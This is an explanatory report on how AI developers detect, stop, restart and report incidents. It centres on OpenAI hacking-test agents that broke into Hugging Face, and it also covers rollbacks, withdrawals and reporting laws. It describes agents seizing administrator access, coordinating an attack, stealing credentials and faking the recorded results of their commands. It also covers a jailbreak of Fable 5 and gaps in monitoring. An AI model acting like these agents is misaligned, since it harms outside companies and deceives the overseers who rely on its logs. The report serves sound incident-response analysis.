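| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had administrator control of the software library | Take the library offline, cancel credentials, rebuild | Diagnosis: they repaired the software but missed the importance of the agents' cooperation | 15 |
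| 7 July | A rebuilt library with some routes closed | Resume the tests | Restart: the agents soon found new routes | 13 |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | No decision | Detection | 9 |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach | Ask, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Connection: they did not yet suspect their own agents | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Investigate, and begin stopping tests that evening | Speed | 1 |
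| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Block the test and tell Hugging Face | The process worked | 0 |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every system using the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found one more version still running and shut it down.

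The stop came 55 days after the first internal sighting and nine days after the breach began. Both figures are a little rough, because OpenAI dates the sighting only to around 26 May and responders had begun stopping runs on the evening of 19 July.

By 20 July the breach of Hugging Face had been over for a week. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think an unexpected outside process probably ended those runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's stop therefore came too late to help Hugging Face, though it ended an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

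Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is clearly right for July, because OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened, and better monitoring would have shortened the last nine of the 55 days. But OpenAI's people had already seen a lot in the 46 days before the breach began, and making use of that time required somebody to act on what colleagues knew.

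The June decision is the hardest to judge. Responders knew that the scanning came from a hacking test, and agents in such tests do scan networks. But they also knew that these agents were using a piece of OpenAI's infrastructure to reach further into the research network and to communicate with each other. If pausing the run would have done 1% as much harm as a serious breakout, staff needed to be more than 99% sure that no such breakout would follow before letting it continue. They may have been that sure, but OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, counts this among the report's main omissions. Agents had taken administrator control of the software library the day before the alert. A pause and a thorough search on 27 June might have revealed this eight days sooner.

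In early July the responders sensibly took the library offline, preserved the evidence, removed a credential that many agents shared, and reported the flaw to the library's maker. But they mostly treated the event as a fault in the library. The same kind of agents then went back to work next to a repaired version of it, with the same impossible tasks and plenty of time. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 9 p.m. Universal Time on 7 July, and according to OpenAI, agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

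Different people held different pieces of the evidence, which was part of the trouble. Suppose someone initially saw a 1% chance that the agents would break into another company, and that each of the three signals, in May, June and early July, was five times as likely if the agents were heading for such a break-in as if they were not. One signal raises the estimate to about 5%, two raise it to 20%, and all three raise it to 56%. The real signals overlapped, so the true increase would have been smaller. Still, someone who knew about all three had much more reason to worry than someone who knew about only one. A shared record of odd agent behaviour, which responders have to read before they close an alert, would be an easy way to bring the evidence together.

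The same applies to 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the breach as any customer would, to find out whether its data was safe. When the two companies compared details on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed that name, but if the companies had exchanged technical details on the 17th, they might have made the connection up to three days earlier. A company that runs large hacking tests should probably check its own logs whenever somebody announces an unexplained attack by AI agents.

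Even the alert that finally worked left the agents time to do damage. It came at 12:03 p.m. Universal Time on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. That is quick for a large company on a Sunday, but in those five and a half hours agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also made themselves an administrator account.

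### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since connected the monitors that read its models' written reasoning to a system that alerts security and research staff. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

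Under the new rule, the staff on call would need good evidence to keep a run going, whereas in June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

The rule was incomplete when OpenAI announced it in August. The company was still building the default action, which would terminate tests automatically if nobody answered a page. It was also still working out its severity levels, which teams must respond, and who decides on pauses, isolation, warnings to affected companies and restarts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual aim.

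If the same limits had applied on 19 July, the pause would have come by 1:03 p.m., an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. That assumes the responders would have known what to pause, but they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is still developing the tools to find and halt every run of a given kind. Until then, responders who can't tell which test is responsible may have to either pause far more than necessary or pause nothing.

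An hour can also be too long. On 11 July, working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the agents first extracted data from one of the company's servers. A person with 30 minutes to receive the alert and another 30 to think about it could not have prevented that. But the agents then took most of a day to gain administrator access across several groups of servers, so a one-hour response could still have prevented the worst of the breach. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. If later agents work faster, people will have to leave more of the first response to software.

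The term "false positive" could also cause trouble. The June alert was accurate in that agents were scanning the network, but the staff thought this was acceptable in a hacking test. If responders can still close an alert by calling the behaviour normal for the test, the new rule might not have changed the outcome in June. OpenAI's planned severity levels should help, because they will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. A responder would then have to show that the behaviour did not happen or that somebody had authorised it.

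OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the older monitors did not run on these tests and the agents were frank in their written reasoning. Before joining in, many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was wrong or outside their task. With 24 hours' warning and the one-hour limit, OpenAI would have had 23 hours to spare.

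But OpenAI made this check after it knew what to look for, and it had tuned the monitoring for its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the deployed monitor benefited from that tuning, a new kind of misconduct would be harder to detect. The agents also experimented with faking the recorded results of their commands. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, although all were small and obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two may be describing different logs, and anyone relying on the monitors would want to know whether they are.

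The larger weakness in the claim is that a page alerts a person but does not stop the run. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again by 7 July. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the run, so the rule about pausing matters more than the extra day of warning.

### What outsiders examined and what they criticised

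Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research; both are independent research groups. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 11 July the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Someone on call therefore can't reliably judge how serious an event will become from the number of agents involved at the time of the alert.

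The three reviewers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They disclosed that this model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident and that they couldn't rule out being misled by it. They also agreed with OpenAI not to cover the company's safeguards, investigation process or planned fixes, and almost all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their review is the best source on what the agents did, but it doesn't assess the decisions people made in May, June and early July.

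In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company that let the models escape also chose the investigators and decided what they could see. They accept that the limits may have had good reasons, and they credit OpenAI for inviting anyone. The objection still holds for the human decisions, because OpenAI is almost the only source on them. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the main point. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter account it wrote "should have".

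In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026), Jake Williams, who teaches for the cybersecurity research firm IANS, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the security team knew agents were exploiting the software library and still did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. That may be too harsh for the decisions in May and June, when each group had only part of the evidence. The charge is much harder to rebut for the restart on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents controlled the library. IANS advises companies to define in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, isolate any agent that shows it, and investigate before restoring access.

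Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the description of the event as agents going rogue. They count 64 days of operational failures, from the May sighting to the last shutdown on 29 July, and argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. The record of decisions supports them on management's responsibility, because people chose the test, loosened its safeguards, received the warnings and approved the restart. OpenAI says that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed.

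Nguyen and colleagues go too far in places. They attach the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted those on a message board that began on 8 July, after the restart. The June responders were looking at an earlier board, for which nobody has published comparable figures. Nguyen and colleagues also see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, and the tests did stop once OpenAI decided to stop them. But the agents got past a repaired system within hours, so an investigator who ignored their behaviour would miss why the July repairs failed.

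OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it strengthened its safeguards, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Around the start of October, the company fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, the next engineer who is paged at night and has 30 minutes to decide whether to halt a colleague's experiment will probably have heard about the firings.

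## Restricting, rolling back or shutting down a system, and restarting it

An engineer who decides to act on an alarm must choose how much to switch off, then confirm that it has stopped. At the payroll company, this took three hours. The table lists the main actions a company can take, from mildest to most severe.

| Action | How fast it works | Who can do it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
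| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes, if one system controls access | The business running the agent, or the developer for tools it supplies | Tasks that need the tool |
| Limit users | Minutes for known accounts; far longer if the company can't tell who is who | Whoever runs the service | The work of everyone cut off, including innocent users |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for a very large service | The developer | Improvements in the new version, and software that customers adapted to it |
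| Suspend internal use | Hours for the systems on record, days to find the rest | The developer's management | Research and much of the staff's daily work |
| End a training run | Minutes | The engineers running it, or the owner of the data centre | Work since the last saved copy, and the schedule |
| Lock away the weights | Hours, or longer if partners hold copies | The developer's security team | All further use, including most research on the fault |
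| Withdraw the product | Hours on the developer's own service | The developer, plus every other firm that hosts the model | Everything customers have built on it |

The rollback and withdrawal times come from two public cases described below. The others are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

Removing a tool does the least damage, but it works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. If the invented hospital had removed its agent's command line after the agent found the administrator's password, the hospital would have needed to change the password too.

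A company can limit users by blocking particular people or by admitting only those it has approved. Blocking is quick, but people can get around it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspects got around controls meant to keep out users in certain parts of the world. Admitting only approved users is more reliable, and a company can do this from the start. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that when Google finished Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, it gave access only to a limited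 group.

Ending a training run is usually reversible, because engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Suppose a run uses chips that cost $3 million a day and saves a checkpoint every four hours. A sudden stop loses two hours of work on average, or about $250,000. After that, the company pays $3 million for each day the chips stand idle, unless it can use them for something else. The company also has to keep track of the checkpoints, since staff may already be using one as an agent.

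Locking away the weights means cutting off nearly everyone's access to the stored files. This makes theft harder and, unlike deletion, keeps the weights available for investigators to study. But a server already running the model has the weights in its memory and no longer needs the files, so the company has to shut down those servers as well.

Which action a company should try first depends on whether staff know the cause. If they know that one stolen key caused the trouble, they can cancel the key and leave everything else running. If they don't know the cause, it is safer to begin with a stop that covers every plausible cause and relax it as the investigation rules causes out. Starting with the mildest action and working up may take too long. Suppose each action takes an hour to carry out and another hour to show whether it has worked. Four attempts would take eight hours, and the faster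 version of the payroll company's agent needs only five hours to reach the bank details.

### The deployment corrections framework

The idea of preparing a range of such actions in advance goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It describes what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release, and adapts its approach from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents.

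They list five kinds of correction: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often people can use the model, limits on its abilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them to suit the danger. A filter on the model's answers works well against someone seeking a weapon design, because a single answer could cause the harm, but a cap on requests works better against someone spreading false stories, because the harm depends on how many they spread.

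O'Brien and colleagues also considered who should have the authority to stop an AI system. They suggest sharing it, as Toyota did by letting any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause the line. They would automate the response to failures that move too fast for people, and let people act even if no automatic threshold has been crossed. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m., the security team has worked out that something has been hacked. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further permission.

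A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and added that developers need thresholds and continuous logging to support it. That December, Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all still lacked clear and detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic promised procedures for severe jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, but its policy gave no details.

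Adoption has improved since then, mostly after something went wrong. The federal guidance now asks companies for policies on taking a model offline, and OpenAI has been building automatic termination for its tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock and promised to begin preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

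The 2023 framework covers models that people access through a service the developer controls. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests or internal use, when there was no customer access to restrict, so a company also needs a plan for stopping its own staff's work.

### Two repairs, in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made its responses far too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

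OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

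OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when they are hard to measure.

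The 2026 case was a full withdrawal. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told the US government, which on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model.

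The order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company was removing access by the end of that day. Its other models stayed available. A company can use a milder correction only if it has already built the means to apply it, which here would have required a way to identify its users.

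| | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release began | 24 April 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Problem recognised | 27 April | By 12 June |
| First action | New system prompt the same night | Withdrawal the same evening |
| Repair complete | 29 April | 1 July |
| Release to recognition | 3 days | At most 3 days |
| Recognition to repair | 2 days | 19 days |

In both cases the problem was recognized in about three days, and the first action followed within hours. The repair took more than nine times as long for Fable 5 as for GPT-4o. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o that it knew was acceptable, and it didn't need anyone's permission. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so there was no earlier version to restore. Anthropic had to train a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests) and then convince several government agencies that it worked.

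The two sides also disagreed about whether there was much to fix. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could identify the same software flaws. Quartz reported that more than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter arguing that the order took the best tools away from defenders without meaningfully reducing risk. The presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The Hacker News (2026), which quotes Sacks, also cites a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. The published evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but if that report is right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

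Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) explains some of the delay. According to a US official, Anthropic arrived in Washington hoping to prove it had already solved the problem, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA judged its changes insufficient. Agency heads then approved the further fixes one by one. A developer could avoid some of this argument by agreeing with its regulator beforehand on how to grade a jailbreak.

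A day-long rollback was fast enough for a model that flattered people, but it would have been much too slow against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's change to the system prompt is the more useful precedent here, because it was a quick, partial fix that reduced the harm while engineers prepared the slower, more complete one.

### A study of responses to AI incidents

Two famous cases can't show how organisations usually respond. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each with one news article. They used a language model to extract every action anyone took in response, and could classify the responses in 6,893 entries (71%).

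Popchanovska and colleagues started from a list of 23 types of safety measure that MIT researchers had drawn from 13 published frameworks. The list included risk management, testing and disclosure, but had no separate category for restricting a system after a failure. Popchanovska's team added one, along with categories for legal action, financial remedies and denial. They also added incident investigation and training to the existing categories.

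| Database | Entries collected | Responses of the added types |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | 41.9% |

Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries, depending on the database, had at least one response of an added type. The published frameworks therefore had no separate category for responses that appear in most of the incidents. These proportions combine shutdowns with lawsuits, fines and denials, so they don't show how often a company shut something down.

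The study probably undercounts slow corrections. For two of the databases, Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article listed for each incident, and for the third they used the first report. A journalist writing on the day of a failure can quote an apology or a denial, but can't describe a rollback that happens two weeks later. Engineers also make many fixes that journalists never hear about. The researchers had a second AI model check a sample of the extracted actions, and it rated 86.7% of them as faithful to the articles. The study did not test whether the reported responses were carried out or worked.

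### Customers who depend on the system

Early withdrawals were easier. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that few customers had come to depend on either, and they feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more software relied on them. This suggests that a developer should watch a model most closely in the first days after release, when withdrawing it causes the least disruption. Holding a model back before release causes even less. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

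Withdrawing Fable 5 caused trouble even though it had been out for only three days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Politicians abroad worried about relying on models that another country can restrict, according to Fortune (2026), and calls grew for countries to control their own. A sudden stop could be dangerous for some customers, such as a hospital that no longer employs enough human readers to go back to them.

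O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. The developer would contact customers in safety-critical work first, and might let them keep access when everyone else loses it. However, the failure continues for these exempt customers. In the scenario with the hijacked requests, about 15% of their requests still went wrong. An older model may have the same fault, so the developer has to check for it before offering that model as a replacement.

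Contracts can pressure a company to restart too soon. A promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time allows only 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a one-day withdrawal would break it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for safety corrections and want the company to settle refunds before it releases the model.

Lost revenue matters for the same reason. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer $30 million a day for 20 days, or $600 million, and letting the fault continue might cost it $3 billion. By the rule for stopping under doubt, the developer should withdraw the model if the chance of the larger loss is above 20%. A fallback that preserves half of the revenue lowers that threshold to 10%, so preparing one makes the developer readier to stop.

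Customers also need to know that a restriction exists, because a business whose software suddenly performs worse may otherwise spend days looking for a fault in its own code. In June, users accused Anthropic of quietly limiting what Fable 5 would do for AI researchers, and Fortune (2026) reports that even safety experts who usually side with the company objected.

Companies also tend to impose restrictions faster than they refine them. Fable 5's biology filters had been diverting everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut these diversions by about 85% in August, two months after the release. Setting a review date for each restriction would help, and might make staff less reluctant to impose restrictions.

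### Finding every running copy

A frontier model may run in several versions on thousands of machines, some of them owned by other firms. Anthropic's customers could also get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic restored the model on its own services on 1 July, it could promise only to restore it on those companies' platforms as quickly as possible. A developer needs each host to agree in advance to stop a model within a set time, and it needs a contact at each host who can be reached at night.

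Even when a company restricts its own system, it can overlook one of the ways people reach it. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had found xAI's chatbot, Grok, producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the separate Grok app still made images for anyone.

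The following Wednesday, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing, as DW reported. X also said that only subscribers would be able to create or edit images. On Thursday afternoon, six days after the first restriction, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change pictures through an edit button. xAI might have done better to restrict the image model itself, so that the limit applied to every request.

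Internal copies are harder to find because staff make them for experiments and forget them. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running version of its research model. The simplest protection is to register every copy when it starts and have it shut down automatically unless someone renews its permission, so that forgotten copies stop without anyone having to find them.

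A company without a complete register can estimate how many running copies it has missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team searches the billing records and finds 90 copies, while another searches the network traffic and finds 80. If 72 are on both lists, the second team found 80% of the first team's copies. If it was equally good at finding the others, its 80 copies are 80% of the total, so about 100 exist. Together the teams found 98, so they missed about two. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find, as they would be if an agent had hidden them.

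### Published and stolen weights

All of these actions require the developer to control the machines that run the model, or the firms that control them to cooperate. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, the developer loses that control, because the weights are a file and every copy is complete and works offline. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on open models "largely unenforceable".

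Asking people to delete a model they have downloaded would not reliably take it out of circulation. If 10,000 people have downloaded it and 99.9% of them comply, ten copies remain, and any one of their owners can put the file back online. The people who refuse are also likely to include those who want the model for something harmful.

A developer can still make the model harder to get and run. It can take down its own download page and ask other sites and cloud companies to remove the model too, which deters casual users and those who can't afford their own computers. Cloud companies can do the most to restrict the largest models, because these need expensive hardware. Speed matters more after a theft than after a publication, because the thief may not have passed the file on yet, and police who act quickly may be able to seize the only stolen copy.

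Most of the remaining work is protecting whatever the model might attack. The developer knows best what the model can do, and it can warn the makers of vulnerable software and help them fix the flaws before others exploit them. It can also use the model to test its own defences. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise attacks that defeat the safeguards of a rival company's stronger model. The rival withdraws its model, gets a copy of the leaked model, and trains its filters against the attacks that the copy generates.

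Withdrawing a hosted model may keep a dangerous ability out of the public's hands for only about four to seven months, since open models have lately matched the hacking skills of closed ones within that time. That can be enough time to repair a lot of software if work starts at once.

### What to show before a restart

O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing before a model returns to use, preferably with outside experts, and for an extremely high standard if the model has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. Some models may never meet that standard. In practice, staff have to show that they understand the cause of the failure, that the fix works against variations of the original problem, that monitors would catch a recurrence, and that they could stop the system faster next time. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without fully understanding the cause.

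The payroll company could meet these conditions within a few days. It would find out how the engineer's key got into the old script and search its other scripts for more keys. It would then put the agent back in a sealed copy of the system, plant a new key, and see whether the agent used it. If the agent did, deleting the old key would not have been enough, and the company would need to stop the agent from using any key that nobody had given it. Finally, the company would check that the new alarm went off and that the off switch worked.

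For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This is a good result against a single attempt, but at exactly 99%, someone who tried 100 independent variations would have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. The figure is therefore convincing only if, as Anthropic also claims, the few answers that get through contain too little detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The drawback of the new classifier was that the model blocked harmless programming requests more often, passing them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

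Anthropic has proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks that could also guide decisions about restarting a system. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could learn it. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. Anthropic developed the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after a dispute in which Anthropic had a lot to lose, so regulators should test the scoring on cases that Anthropic did not choose.

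Someone outside the project team should decide whether to restart a system, because the team will want its project back. O'Brien and colleagues point to Covid-19 vaccine trials, which several drug companies paused when a participant fell ill. An independent board investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped or continuing slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed its advice. This process took time, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. An AI company could use a smaller version, in which one senior person from outside the project makes the decision by a deadline.

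A staged return limits the damage if the fix fails. Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations after the government approved the move on 26 June, several days before Fable 5 returned to the public. The length of each stage should depend on how rare the failure is. Suppose an agent misbehaved once in every 10,000 tasks, and the company restarts it on 10,000 tasks a day. If the fix did nothing, the company would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failure on the first day. The chance of seeing none in the first three days would be 5%. The staff also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it measured whether users liked the answers.

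### Drills

A shutdown plan that looks sound can still fail because a password has expired or a hosting provider has changed its phone number. The federal guidance recommends that organisations rehearse, and O'Brien and colleagues want operators trained on the most likely or most serious failures. The most useful measurement from a drill is the time between the order to stop and the moment the last copy stops.

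To test a shutdown realistically, a manager could start 20 harmless copies of the system in odd places, including a partner's data centre and a researcher's forgotten experiment, and then order a shutdown at two in the morning without warning. If the team finds 18, it has missed 10%, and at that rate about 30 copies would still be running in a real emergency with 300. Finding all 20 is encouraging, but a team that misses 13% of copies on average would still find all 20 about 6% of the time.

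The drill should include an agent that tries to avoid being shut down. Testers can tell an agent in a sealed environment to stay running by any means it can find, such as starting a second program or saving instructions for a later copy. If it succeeds, the engineers learn about the weakness in the shutdown procedure without harming anyone. Engineers should also switch customers to the fallback during some drills, with the customers' agreement, because a hospital that has never tried working without the system can't know how long it would cope.

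If the drill takes six hours and a fast agent could do serious harm in five, the company can fix the problem before any alarm goes off. It can run fewer copies, build a better off switch, or remove permissions until the agent would need more than six hours to do serious harm. Removing permissions is usually quickest, and the company can restore them once a later drill takes less time.

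## Reporting and investigating incidents

Stopping an agent ends the danger at one company, but other companies may be running similar agents on the same faulty software. They can fix it only if somebody tells them about it. Governments also want to know how often such failures happen and whether they are becoming more common. The company that had the failure holds nearly all of this information, but sharing it can bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

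California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to report incidents. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March, and it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
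| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
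| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
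| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York deadline and penalties come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Illinois has a similar law with the same 72-hour limit and starting date as New York's, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories must also provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

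The deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the bill limits to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

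If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could know within a day and still have no duty to report an incident to California until somebody got hurt. By then the intelligence service would have had plenty of time to copy the model.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the breach of Hugging Face met the definition shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deception could apply.

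Whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company is debatable. They got around restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, but an agent that uses every means available isn't necessarily hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because this test was meant to bring out hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest thing to show is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and that a breach with limited financial harm is far from mass injury.

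They wrote in July, before independent reviewers found that some of the agents had experimented with faking the recorded results of their commands. The finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it does little to show an increased risk of catastrophe. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September. Fischer and Presta judged that no breakout had clearly met it as of the end of November.

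A developer may need weeks of investigation to learn whether a model deceived it, and outsiders may need the report to judge whether the risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a report only when certain facts hold, though the report is supposed to establish those facts. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that show a safeguard has failed. An engineer could recognise most of these events on the day they happen.

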